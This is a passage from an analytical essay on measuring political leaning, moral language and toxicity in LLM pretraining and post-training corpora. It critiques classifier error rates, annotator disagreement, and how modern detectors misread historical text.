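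If set phrases cause many of the matches, the seven in eight matches that the domain list misses include pages that nobody in the government wrote or ordered. An auditor measuring how often the state's wording appears in a model's training data should still count those pages. A domain list is the better tool for measuring how much text state outlets published, because it leaves them out.

Searching for reused text misses paraphrases, translations, and original articles on state websites that are not in the reference collection. The 622,000 articles represent only two of the ways in which the Chinese state influences the press. When the researchers used a much larger collection from the state news agency Xinhua and the main television news, they found a higher match rate. The method also requires a reference collection, which was possible here because the Chinese state sent newspapers scripts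 to print. It would suit other texts that people copy word for word, such as a catechism or a party manifesto, but not a moral outlook that people express in their own words.

### What a source label leaves open

On some subjects, the publisher is a good guide to what a page says. Li and colleagues compared controlled outlets from Russia and Ukraine. In English, the Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while the Ukrainian ones wrote that Russia "annexed" it. They also had a program choose the yes-or-no questions that would best reveal which country an article about Crimea came from. For 93.9% of the articles, its questions included whether the article described Crimea as part of Russia.

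But most of what these outlets publish is not about Crimea. The researchers extracted about 861,000 factual statements from Russian- and Ukrainian-language articles, and only 2,787 of them, or 0.3%, fell into topics about Crimea. Many of the others concerned administration and the economy. The publisher's nationality may reveal little about what position, if any, an article on energy regulation takes.

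Finding a copied passage also doesn't show whether a document supports the text it copies. The researchers note that news outlets outside China quote scripted articles directly. An essay attacking a government script could quote enough of it to pass the threshold, and the method would count the essay along with newspapers that printed the script under orders.

Labels for whole websites are even weaker when a site hosts other people's writing. A Victorian sermon in a digital library has the library's address, which gives no information about the preacher. Even a broadcaster that writes all its own material covers many subjects in many voices. A single state broadcaster could have published the recipe with its "good daughter", the sermon on obedience and the report on the minister's plan for schools, and all three would have the same label.

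## Labelling samples of documents with classifiers

A classifier labels each document separately, unlike a publisher's label, so it could in principle tell the recipe, the sermon and the news report apart. But classifiers are slow. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Tanise Ceron and colleagues used two language models as classifiers and needed about a day to label 100,000 documents on one graphics processor. At that rate, labelling Dolma's 4.4 billion documents would take about 120 years. Auditors therefore label a random sample and extrapolate from it.

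### From a sample to a corpus

Reservoir sampling draws the sample in one pass through the corpus. It keeps the first *N* documents, then gives each later document a chance of *N*/*i* of replacing a randomly chosen document in the sample, where *i* is the later document's position in the corpus. Every document has the same chance of being in the final sample, and the method works even when the size of the corpus is not known in advance.

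The auditor then runs a classifier on the sample. The classifier may be a word list, a small network trained on labelled examples, or a large language model with written instructions. The auditor also runs it on documents that people have labelled, to find out how often it errs. The auditor then uses the share of the sample that gets a label, ideally corrected for these errors, to estimate the share in the whole corpus.

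Sampling error is small when the sample is large. Ceron and colleagues used a classifier to label 473,837 documents from Dolma 3 and found that 3.84% were labelled left-leaning, with a margin of sampling error of only about 0.05 percentage points. A larger sample would narrow that margin but would not correct the classifier's mistakes, which are a much bigger problem.

### Left and right in six datasets

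Ceron and colleagues chose three open models whose training data does not overlap: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sampled 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from most of the other datasets, leaving out collections of code and mathematics, then dropped non-English text. For Olmo 3, they also sampled Dolmino 3, a smaller and more heavily filtered collection used at the end of pretraining, and two post-training datasets. One contains example conversations for the model to imitate, and the other contains pairs of better and worse replies.

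Two mid-sized language models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document as left, neutral or right. If one model chose neutral and the other chose a side, the document got that side's label. If they chose opposite sides, it got Gemma's label. Counting a document as neutral only when both models called it neutral finds more political text but also produces more false positives.

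| Dataset | Use | Documents | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, Olmo 3 | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining, Olmo 3 | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example conversations | Post-training, Olmo 3 | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
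| Pairs of replies | Post-training, Olmo 3 | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The post-training data had less than half as much political text as the pretraining corpora, but that text was more lopsided. Part of the imbalance may come from model-written replies to sensitive requests. When Ceron and colleagues grouped the political documents by topic, some of the common topics in the post-training data had keywords such as "stereotypes", "inclusive", "harmful" and "respect".

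The topics also suggest that the two labels cover more than party politics. In Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and The Pile, a topic with the keywords "god", "jesus", "church" and "bible" was among the most common for right-leaning documents but not for left-leaning ones. The labelling instructions list "traditional values" as a mark of the right, so some of these documents may be devotional texts unrelated to elections or taxes.

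The wording of the instructions greatly affected some models' performance. Ceron and colleagues tried 14 versions on news articles, and the F1 score of Llama 3.3, which they did not use in the end, ranged from 0.51 to 0.72. They picked a version that worked well for all the open models, and their final pair reached 0.73.

### When errors outnumber the thing counted

Ceron and colleagues validated the classifier on two human-labelled datasets. The larger, NewsLean, contains articles from the 94 most-visited American news outlets of 2019. Two annotators with postgraduate training rated each article from 1 (very left) to 7 (very right), and a third settled disagreements. The researchers used 1,148 left, 1,148 neutral and 627 right articles. The classifier had 83% precision and 59% recall for "left", and 80% precision and 75% recall for "right".

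These numbers give the false-positive rate, the share of articles that lack a property but still get its label. A recall of 59% means the classifier found about 677 of the 1,148 left-leaning articles. If those were 83% of the articles it labelled left, it labelled about 816 articles left, 139 of them wrongly. Those 139 came from 1,775 neutral and right-leaning articles, so the false-positive rate was 7.8%.

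The false-positive rate for the left label must be lower on Dolma 3 than the 7.8% that the validation figures imply. At that rate, even a corpus with no left-leaning documents would have 7.8% of its documents labelled left, twice the 3.84% that Ceron and colleagues found in Dolma 3. The same is true of the right label, where the validation figures imply a false-positive rate of 5.1% and only 2.17% of Dolma 3 got the label.

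A lower rate on web text makes sense, because a page selling garden furniture gives a classifier little opportunity to see politics in it. If a tenth of web documents resembled political news and the classifier made all its mistakes there, the false-positive rate for "left" would be about 0.8%. But nobody has measured it, and the true prevalence depends on it heavily. If *r* is the recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *q* the share of documents that got the label, the true share is

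*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

The table applies this formula to Dolma 3, with the recall from the news articles and four guesses at the false-positive rates.

| Assumed false positives, left | Assumed false positives, right | True share, left | True share, right | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 6.5% | 2.9% | 2.2 |
| 1.5% | 1% | 4.1% | 1.6% | 2.6 |
| 3% | 2% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 6.4 |
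| 3% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 0.7 |

All four rows would produce exactly the counts that Ceron and colleagues report. The second and third rows assume about the same proportion of false positives as on the news articles, three on the left for every two on the right. As long as that proportion holds, left-leaning documents are the majority at any error rate that fits the counts. The majority disappears only if the classifier's mistakes on web text fall mostly on one side, as in the last row. So the lean to the left is probably real, but its size could be very different from the published 1.77.

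Ceron and colleagues point out that their classifier misses many left-leaning documents, so the true share may be higher than they report. It is higher only if the classifier misses more left-leaning documents than it wrongly labels as left-leaning.

Ceron and colleagues drew their second validation set, StancePol, from a training corpus, Dolma. Two annotators labelled 200 documents, and this test used the 81 that leaned consistently left and the 64 that leaned consistently right. The classifier did better here than on news, with a precision of 97% for "left" and 85% for "right". However, the test included no neutral documents, so a "left" label could be wrong only if the text leaned right. About 94% of documents in the corpus itself are neutral according to the classifier, and most false positives would come from neutral documents.

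People could estimate the precision of each label to within about five percentage points by reading 400 random documents from Dolma 3 that the classifier had labelled left and 400 it had labelled right. Finding the political documents the classifier missed takes more work because they are scattered among the neutral ones. Ceron and colleagues made a rough check by grouping 30,000 neutral documents by topic. The largest groups included casual conversation, programming and arithmetic, and about 2% of the documents fell into a group on government and elections. This suggests that the classifier did not miss a large amount of political text, but the check does not measure false positives.

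### A check by news outlet

Ceron and colleagues also estimated the imbalance from web addresses. They classified each of the 94 outlets in NewsLean as left-leaning if more of its articles were labelled left than right, and as right-leaning otherwise. Then they counted the documents from each group of outlets. In RefinedWeb, 1.34% of documents came from left-leaning outlets and 0.22% from right-leaning ones. The figures were 1.09% and 0.20% for Dolma 3, and 0.10% and 0.02% for Dolmino 3. The Pile and the post-training datasets don't include web addresses.

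The advantage of this check is that the outlets' labels come from human readers, so the language models' tendencies can't have influenced them. It is less clear whether the models influenced the counts. Ceron and colleagues call the estimate "classifier-free", but they also mention restricting it to documents that the classifier had labelled left or right.

A bigger problem is that 74 of the 94 outlets on the list are left-leaning. If every outlet had supplied the same number of documents, 79% of the documents would have come from left-leaning ones. The actual figures were 80% to 86%, so the result mostly reflects which outlets were popular in 2019 and how the rule sorted them. Under that rule, an outlet with 90 neutral articles, six left-leaning ones and four right-leaning ones counts as left-leaning.

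Among large news sites, the check therefore shows an imbalance in the same direction as the classifier does. It can't correct the classifier's counts, because it covers less than 2% of each corpus and leaves out the blogs, forums and organisations' websites that supply most of the text.

### Stances on eight policy issues

A document's general leaning is a crude measure, so Ceron and colleagues also labelled stances on particular policies. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to decide whether a document supported or opposed each of eight policies, or did neither. For each policy they calculated a score:

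score = (*s* − *o*) / (*s* + *o*)

where *s* is the number of supporting documents and *o* the number of opposing ones. A score of 1 means that every document with a stance supports the policy, and −1 that every one opposes it. The table gives the results for RefinedWeb, along with the kappa of the two people who labelled StancePol.

| Policy | Support | Oppose | Score | Annotators' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
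| More environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Larger welfare state | 658 | 310 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 | 0.80 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 | 0.66 |
| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts) | 287 | 689 | −0.41 | 0.48 |
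| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 | 0.70 |

On all eight issues, the balance is on the side that Ceron and colleagues class as left. The other corpora lean the same way on every issue, but on foreign policy and free markets, Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 differ significantly from RefinedWeb and The Pile in how strongly they lean. The example conversations take a stronger stance than the pretraining corpora on five issues, and the pairs of replies do so on three.

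Even many labelling errors would not explain the large scores, but errors might explain the small ones. On law and order, GPT-5.4-mini had a precision of 69% on StancePol, and the score of −0.13 corresponds to a split of 43% to 57%. A slight tendency to mislabel reports about police misconduct as opposition to policing could produce that split.

The opposition to free markets contrasts with the earlier study of C4, where most texts on the free market supported it. The corpora differ, but how the documents were found probably matters more, since a random sample doesn't favour the side that uses the phrase "free market".

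### How closely models match their training data

To compare the corpora with the models, Ceron and colleagues took 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare on at least three days a week. They wrote six versions of each statement, combined each version with 12 sets of instructions, and collected 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 per statement. They calculated each model's stance on the same eight issues from these answers and correlated it with the documents' scores.

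| Model | Dataset | Correlation | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3, pretrained only | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, pretrained only | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3, after example conversations | Example conversations | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, after pairs of replies | Pairs of replies | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, final version | Pairs of replies | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
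| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average is 0.88. All the results are statistically significant except the one for Pythia, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to the model's many invalid answers. The intervals are wide because each correlation is calculated from eight points.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because four of the policies are left-wing and four are right-wing, so any model that leans left will match any corpus that leans left. A model that took the left-wing side on all eight issues with equal force would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, slightly higher than Falcon 2's. The figures mainly show that the corpora and the models lean the same way. There is a little evidence of a closer match, since both had their weakest stance on law and order.

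The corpora also resemble each other too closely for the study to link a model to its own training data in particular. Their scores have an average correlation of 0.96, and those of RefinedWeb and The Pile correlate at 0.997, so Pythia would have matched RefinedWeb about as poorly as it matched The Pile. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that correlations between models and corpora can't show that changing the data would change the model, because only a training experiment could show that.

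### Word lists for moral language

A left-right label describes a sermon on obedience poorly. For moral content, researchers have built classifiers around the five moral foundations, the simplest of which are word lists. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines the three lists in common use: the original Moral Foundations Dictionary (591 words), its successor (2,104 words) and the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, or eMFD (3,270 words).

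Experts chose the words for the first two lists. The eMFD came from an experiment in which several hundred people each looked for one foundation in news articles and highlighted every passage that expressed it. A word's weight for a foundation is the share of its appearances that people looking for that foundation highlighted. For example, "suffer" has a weight of 0.32 for care because people looking for care highlighted it 32% of the time. A document's score is the average weight of its words that are on the list.

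Nearly 90% of the words in the eMFD are in neither of the other two lists. Some of its most heavily weighted words are moral cues only in news from a particular time and place. "Swamp" is among the strongest signs of sanctity and "rigged" among the strongest signs of fairness, presumably because the articles were mostly about American politics between 2012 and 2017. The word "swamp" would also raise the sanctity score of a blog post about birdwatching.

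The expert lists also contain assumptions. The second list puts "father" under authority and "mother" under care, so posts from a Reddit forum about family quarrels scored higher on authority if they mentioned a father and higher on care if they mentioned a mother. The cook who wrote "My mother said never to lift the lid" would score for care because of the word "mother". Long documents are also more likely to contain a listed word by chance. One 140-word post about a sister addicted to drugs was labelled as expressing authority because of the single word "refuses".

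Even a well-chosen moral word may come from someone the writer is quoting. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a collection of texts labelled for moral argument, found that moral terms often appear in neutral or reporting text that isn't meant to persuade. A report on a minister's plan for schools, for example, could contain many such terms.

### Trained classifiers and prompted models

Nguyen and colleagues built Mformer to replace the lists. It consists of five copies of RoBERTa, a small language model, each retrained to detect one foundation. The 87,135 short texts in the training set were tweets from 2010 to 2017, sentences from news articles published from 2012 to 2017, and Reddit comments from 2020 and 2021. A text counted as expressing a foundation if at least one annotator thought it did.

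On texts held back from training, Mformer achieved an AUC between 0.83 and 0.85, depending on the moral foundation, well above any of the word lists. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random text that expresses the foundation than to a random one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. Mformer can recognise a moral complaint that contains no obvious moral words. One of its most confident results for fairness was a Reddit comment objecting that the same money gets taxed three times.

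Mformer's accuracy varied widely with the kind of text. It scored 0.91 for authority in tweets, but only 0.71 to 0.75 in news sentences. On four outside datasets, it scored from 0.95 for authority in short stories written by psychologists to 0.65 for the hardest foundation in a set of moral rules of thumb. The training texts average 27 tokens, whereas the median document in C4 has 227, so an auditor would have to split web pages into pieces or accept unknown accuracy. None of the training texts dates from before 2010, so Mformer's accuracy on older writing, such as Victorian sermons, is also unknown.

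Nguyen and colleagues also showed how much the choice of tool can change a finding by repeating an earlier analysis of Reddit posts about family and marriage. The earlier study had used the second word list and concluded that every foundation except fairness was prominent. With Mformer, only loyalty was prominent.

A large language model can label moral content without retraining. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that asking a model about all five moral foundations at once worked much better than asking about each in turn. On Reddit comments, GPT-4o-mini's F1 score rose from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. Adding definitions, examples or a request for reasoning to the prompt brought no significant further gain.

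Whether a prompted model outperforms a trained classifier depends on the text. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), which presents one of Mformer's training sets, found that large language models still performed worse than classifiers trained on the task. Chen and colleagues likewise found that Mformer did better on the kinds of text it was trained on. The prompted model usually did better on other kinds, which would make up most of a pretraining corpus.

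Neither tool measures stance. Nguyen and colleagues merged praise and blame into one label, partly because annotators could not reliably tell them apart, and Chen and colleagues chose to score only whether a moral foundation is relevant. A sermon in favour of obedience and an essay mocking obedience should therefore both score high on authority.

An auditor who wants a percentage also has to choose the score at which a document counts, and AUC doesn't help with that choice. In one of their Reddit studies, Nguyen and colleagues counted the top 20% of posts as expressing each foundation. When Chen and colleagues tested their method on 2,436 passages from ethnographies, they counted the top 5%, because the human labels had shown them that most categories were rare. Both choices were reasonable for comparing texts or models, but an auditor can't set the threshold this way when measuring prevalence,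 because the chosen percentage would become the result.

### Disagreement between annotators

All these accuracy figures depend on the human labels being right, but people disagree about moral content more than about most things. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues, 2022) describes a tweet about Freddie Gray, a Black man who died after an arrest in Baltimore in 2015. It stated that he was unarmed, that the police beat him and that he died. Two annotators labelled it as harm, two as cheating, two as betrayal and two as non-moral, and some chose more than one label. The labels for another tweet, which welcomed the arrest of the officers, depended on whether the annotators sided with the police.

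Mokhberian and colleagues removed the labels that were least consistent with those of similar texts and found that classifiers then scored better. But they did this before setting aside texts for testing, so the test became easier too, and an auditor can't remove the difficult documents from a corpus.

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, measured agreement in Mformer's three sources of training data using a variant of kappa that equals twice the raw agreement minus one.

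| Foundation | Reddit comments | News | Tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanctity | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Loyalty | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Authority | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Care | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Fairness | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.63 |

The high agreement values for loyalty and sanctity on Reddit are misleading because both were rare there, and the statistic does not correct for how easily annotators agree that something is absent. The news values are low partly because annotators chose which passages to highlight, so two people could notice the same idea but mark different sentences.

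Some of the disagreement between annotators is systematic. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) trained a classifier on tweets to predict each of 23 annotators' labels instead of a single correct label. Its average F1 score rose from 0.63 to 0.73, with the largest gains for sanctity and authority. Annotators evidently have stable habits, and some see moral content far more readily than others. An auditor who hires different annotators may therefore get a different prevalence from the same documents, especially for sanctity and authority, the foundations that matter most in religious and traditional texts.

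To handle disagreement, Skorski and Landowska estimated the most likely true label from all the answers and each annotator's apparent reliability. They compared human annotators with Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. On average, the humans missed 52.7% of the moral content and the models missed 19.4%, but the models had a higher false-positive rate (16.1% against 10.1%). The comparison may slightly favour the models, because their answers were also used to estimate the true labels.

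A low miss rate helps in finding examples, but the accuracy of a count depends on the false positives. Suppose 50 of 1,000 web documents truly express sanctity. At these average rates, a model would find 40 of them and wrongly label 153 others, so an audit would report a prevalence of 19% instead of 5%. A typical human annotator would report 12%. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but that would be hard to prove with labels from people who disagree this much.

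Other schemes have similar difficulties. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) uses some 74,000 sentences labelled with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's set of 19 values, which includes tradition and achievement. Even for detecting whether a sentence expresses any of the 19, the F1 score was about 0.73.

### No moral audit of a pretraining corpus yet

No published study seems to have used any of these tools to measure the moral content of a pretraining corpus. The closest is *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which studied some of a model's internal features by finding the passages that most strongly activated them in a sample of 50,000 FineWeb documents. It did not count how many documents expressed each moral foundation.

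Such a count would help test claims researchers already make about training data. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how three open models represent six moral foundations (the usual five plus liberty). Care and sanctity were consistently close together, although moral foundations theory puts them in different groups. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the models' arrangement to "corpus statistics". If that is correct, care and sanctity should often occur together in the training text, which an audit with reliable labels could check.

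Developers have labelled entire web corpora by topic. WebOrganizer, a scheme from 2025, sorts pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. Essential-Web, a corpus released the same year, has labels for subject, type of page, level of education and several kinds of quality. Neither has labels for values or stance. WebOrganizer's topics include "Religion" and "Politics", but a sermon and an attack on the Church would both go under "Religion".

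Topic labels could still make a moral audit more accurate. An auditor could draw several thousand pages from religion and politics, where moral argument is common and false positives do less damage, draw fewer from everything else, and weight the results by the size of each topic. The weights would matter because moral content also appears under unexpected topics, as in the recipe with its "good daughter", which would be labelled as food.

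## Why labels learned from modern text go wrong on old text

Classifiers for toxicity and moral content are mostly trained on recent writing. Mformer's training texts date from 2010 onward, but corpora such as Common Corpus and Dolma include many books that are far older. On these books, a modern classifier can flag harmless passages and miss politely worded prejudice. Most available tests involve toxicity classifiers, which score text for hateful, abusive or violent content.

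### Words whose old sense was harmless

Some errors come from words that became insults after the author used them. For *Chronoberg*, Hegde, Paul and colleagues (2025) ran two modern hate-speech detectors on about 91 million sentences from 25,061 English books in Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The books were published between 1750 and 2000. One detector used a RoBERTa classifier to pick out possible hate speech and Perspective to screen the results. The other was OpenAI's moderation tool. The table gives some harmless sentences that the detectors flagged.

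| Sentence | Period | Meaning | Flagged by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The conversation at supper was very gay" | 1750–99 | The conversation was cheerful | One detector |
| "They carry faggots" | 1850–99 | They carry bundles of sticks | Both |
| "Religion prescribes obedience" | 1850–99 | Same as today | One detector |
| "I may cut you out of my gold expedition, if you get gay" | 1900–49 | A warning not to be cheeky | Both |
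| "Black should never be worn at a wedding" | 1950–2000 | Same as today | Both |

The last sentence is about clothes, and the detectors probably reacted to "black" next to "never". The sentence about religion matters more for an audit of values. If a detector labels a plain statement of religious duty as hateful, it may do the same to a sermon on obeying one's parents.

Hegde and colleagues also estimated how pleasant or unpleasant each word was in each half-century, on a scale from −1 to 1. For each word, they averaged modern people's ratings of the 20 words that occurred in the most similar contexts in books of that period. "Sanctimonious", which once described real holiness, fell from 0.11 in the late eighteenth century to −0.81 in the late twentieth. A classifier that applied the modern sense could mistake praise of a "sanctimonious" clergyman for an attack on him. About 5% of the 336,000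 words changed from positive to negative or the reverse. The individual scores are rough, however. The paper gives two different scores for "homeless" in the same period, −0.56 and −0.28.

Word lists are even more prone to this error because they ignore context. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) describe a dataset of historical newspapers in which "bitch" always meant a female dog or other animal. A filter like C4's, which deletes every page containing a listed word, would remove a dog breeder's advertisement. Large language models can use context, but Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) warn in *HALTT* that these models tend to treat words that are offensive today as if they had always been derogatory.

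### A toxicity classifier on Common Corpus

Arnett and colleagues, including Common Corpus's lead developer, ran an existing RoBERTa toxicity classifier on a sample of that corpus. They then read passages with very high scores and found that many were harmless by their own standards.

| Passage | Score | What Arnett and colleagues suspect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News report of a man attacking his mother with a razor | 0.99 | Words for violence in a text that only describes it |
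| Bible verses about food and tithes | 0.99 | Archaic language |
| French text about church bells | 0.97 | Capital letters, scanning errors, and a language other than English |
| Newspaper text with remarks on discipline, a Chinese proverb, an advert for baking powder and news of a census | Not given | The phrase "fear, hate and strike" and the word "army" |

These examples do not give an error rate, because Arnett and colleagues chose them from the highest scores and do not report how many harmless passages scored low. The classifier might wrongly flag 1% of the old text in Common Corpus, or 30%. It is also unclear whether the classifier has trouble with proverbs, since the only proverb appears inside a longer text that contains both suspect words.

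The causes are also guesses. The Bible verses, from Deuteronomy, are archaic, but they also include the words "dieth", "alien" and "fear", and they forbid the reader to "seethe a kid in his mother's milk". The kid is a young goat, though on the modern web the word usually means a child. The classifier's output may have depended on these words rather than on archaic phrasing such as "thou shalt". Rewriting the verses in modern English with the same nouns would help distinguish the two explanations.

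### Archaic style

Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, ran a similar experiment in the opposite direction. They took 200 modern texts that people had labelled for emotions such as anger and joy, and used GPT-5.4-mini to rewrite them in the English of several earlier periods. An emotion classifier labelled 82% of the original texts correctly, but its accuracy fell sharply as the style became more archaic. Part of the fall may have occurred because the rewriting blurred some of the emotions, but Johansen and colleagues expect real historical text to be harder to classify than a modern model's imitation of it.

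An experiment with modern dialects shows that style can change a toxicity label. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 language models the same sentences in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English. Eighteen of the models rated the vernacular version as more toxic, and all 19 rated it as angrier. It is unclear from this result whether archaic style would raise or lower toxicity scores. Long, formal sentences might lead a classifier to score a harmless text as more toxic because they are unusual, or an insult as less toxic because they sound respectable.

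Older grammatical conventions also cause errors. Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents*, used keywords to sort the people mentioned in colonial newspapers by gender and race. When they checked a sample of 56, many of those wrongly sorted as female were ships or other vessels, which writers traditionally called "she".

### Scanning errors and capital letters

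Most old text reaches a corpus through optical character recognition (OCR), which converts scanned pages to text. Borenstein and colleagues worked with about 13,000 files of Caribbean newspapers, mostly from 1770 to 1876. In the OCR output, "house" became "houfe" and "sold" became "fold" because the software read the long *s* as an *f*. "Majesty" appeared as "majetty", "mujesty", "mojesty" and "majeliy".

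Borenstein and colleagues tested whether a program could learn from the newspapers that such misspellings stood for the correct words. The program gave each word a vector based on the words around it. For 110 common misspellings, they checked whether the correct spelling was among the five words with the nearest vectors. It was in up to 64% of cases when the program used whole words as units, but in only 37% to 41% when words were split into shorter pieces.

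RoBERTa and most current language models also split words into pieces. They are trained on far more text than these newspapers contain, so they may do better. But a classifier trained on clean web text has had little chance to learn that "fold" can mean "sold".

There is less evidence that OCR errors make toxicity labels worse. Arnett and colleagues cite Borenstein and colleagues for this claim, but that study did not test a toxicity classifier. Arnett and colleagues' own example, the French passage, was also in capitals and in a language the classifier may not have learned. They noticed that texts with many capital letters tended to score higher. Writers on the modern web often use capitals for shouting, but old newspapers used them for headlines, names and the first words of advertisements.

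### Prejudice in polite language

A classifier that detects abusive language can miss prejudice expressed without it. The Caribbean newspapers carried notices offering enslaved people for sale, and one describes a "strong active" girl of about 24 as a good cook. The notice treats her as goods, but all its adjectives are complimentary.

Borenstein and colleagues collected the adjectives that old newspapers attached to different groups of people and used a modern word list to score how positive each adjective was. Non-white women had the most positive adjectives of any group. The researchers suggest that this was because sellers stressed agreeable qualities in advertisements for selling these women or hiring them out. An auditor who relied on the scores alone might conclude that the newspapers held non-white women in high regard.

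Hegde and colleagues also report that modern detectors miss historical hate, but most of their examples are weak. The unflagged sentences include "you horse-hair hypocrite, you!" and a complaint that a piece was "stupid beyond expression". Both are rude, but neither attacks a social group. There is less evidence of missed prejudice than of false alarms, partly because missed prejudice is harder to find. A researcher can find false alarms by reading a few hundred flagged passages, but has to search the much larger body of unflagged text to find what a detector missed.

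### How far the detectors disagree

In the books that Hegde and colleagues studied, RoBERTa alone flagged 3.3 million sentences, or nearly 4%. Perspective gave 72% of these a toxicity score below 0.1, and only about 3% a score of 0.5 or more. Hegde and colleagues take this as a sign that RoBERTa raised many false alarms. They are probably right, but Perspective's low scores are weak evidence, because it detected only 39% of the hateful sentences in HateCheck, a test that uses modern examples.

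Reading the sentences that RoBERTa flagged would settle the question, but Hegde and colleagues read only those that Perspective scored at 0.5 or more. They judged 84 of 100 sentences with scores between 0.5 and 0.6 to be hateful. Nobody checked the 97% of flagged sentences that scored below 0.5.

They also compared RoBERTa's flags with their period-specific word scores, assuming that a hateful sentence can't have a positive tone. In the early periods, 59% of the flagged sentences had a positive score, compared with 50% in the later ones. They conclude that detectors perform worse on older text.

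The assumption is doubtful. One author wrote that Bhutanese women were the ugliest he or she had ever seen, yet the sentence scored 0.45, which is clearly positive. About half of all the sentences in the books have positive scores, so the flagged sentences were about as likely to be positive as any others. Either RoBERTa's flags had almost nothing to do with tone or the word scores are too crude to measure it. Either way, the difference between 59% and 50% is hard to interpret.

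### Current language models on old text

No one appears to have published a test of the latest large language models on historical hate speech or moral content. The closest is the second experiment by Johansen and colleagues, on emotion and irony. They drew 200 paragraphs at random from seventeenth-century English books, asked GPT-5.5 to label them, and also labelled them independently.

Averaged over six emotions, GPT-5.5 agreed with them in 94% of cases, but its F1 score was only 0.69. For irony, its F1 score was 0.60. High agreement is easy to reach because most paragraphs lack any given emotion, whereas the F1 score depends on finding the rare paragraphs that have it.

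These figures do not show how much the age of the text contributed. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of only 0.50 on the modern texts in the first experiment, although that task was different. Johansen and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels could also be wrong. They examined two of the paragraphs closely to support their reading, and found that GPT-5.5 had missed the historical context and misread the authors' standpoints. Misreading an author's standpoint would be particularly serious in an audit of values.

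In another cited study, a language model rated political sentiment in speeches from the French Revolution. Its accuracy ranged from 68% to 95%, so high accuracy on one set of labels doesn't guarantee high accuracy on another.

Errors that vary with a text's date are especially misleading because they can create a historical trend that never happened. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) found such errors when six families of language models inferred the climate from centuries-old texts. The more recent the text, the more the errors leaned towards warmth, even after the researchers removed explicit dates. They believe the models infer the period from cues such as vocabulary, and that prior knowledge of the period then overrides the text. A model might make the same mistake with morals, by attributing to an author from the 1850s the views it associates with that decade.

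### Changes within a few years

Language can also change within the lifetime of a classifier. "Gammon" meant ham until people began using it as an insult in British political arguments. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Hatevolution*, where they tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Fifteen of the models had a lower F1 score on hateful posts from 2022 than on those from 2017, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.76 to 0.60.

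Much of this decline probably comes from a drop in the share of hateful posts rather than from changes in language. Judging by the scores of some models that labelled almost nothing as hateful, about half of the posts from 2017 were hateful, compared with about 30% of those from 2022. When hateful posts are rarer, a model's precision and F1 score fall even if its error rates stay the same.

Judging from its published scores, GPT-4o found about 80% of the hateful posts in both years, while its false-alarm rate rose from about 30% to 36%. Even if neither rate had changed, its F1 score would have dropped to about 0.64. The 2017 results seem to come from only about 120 posts, so the rise in false alarms could be due to chance.

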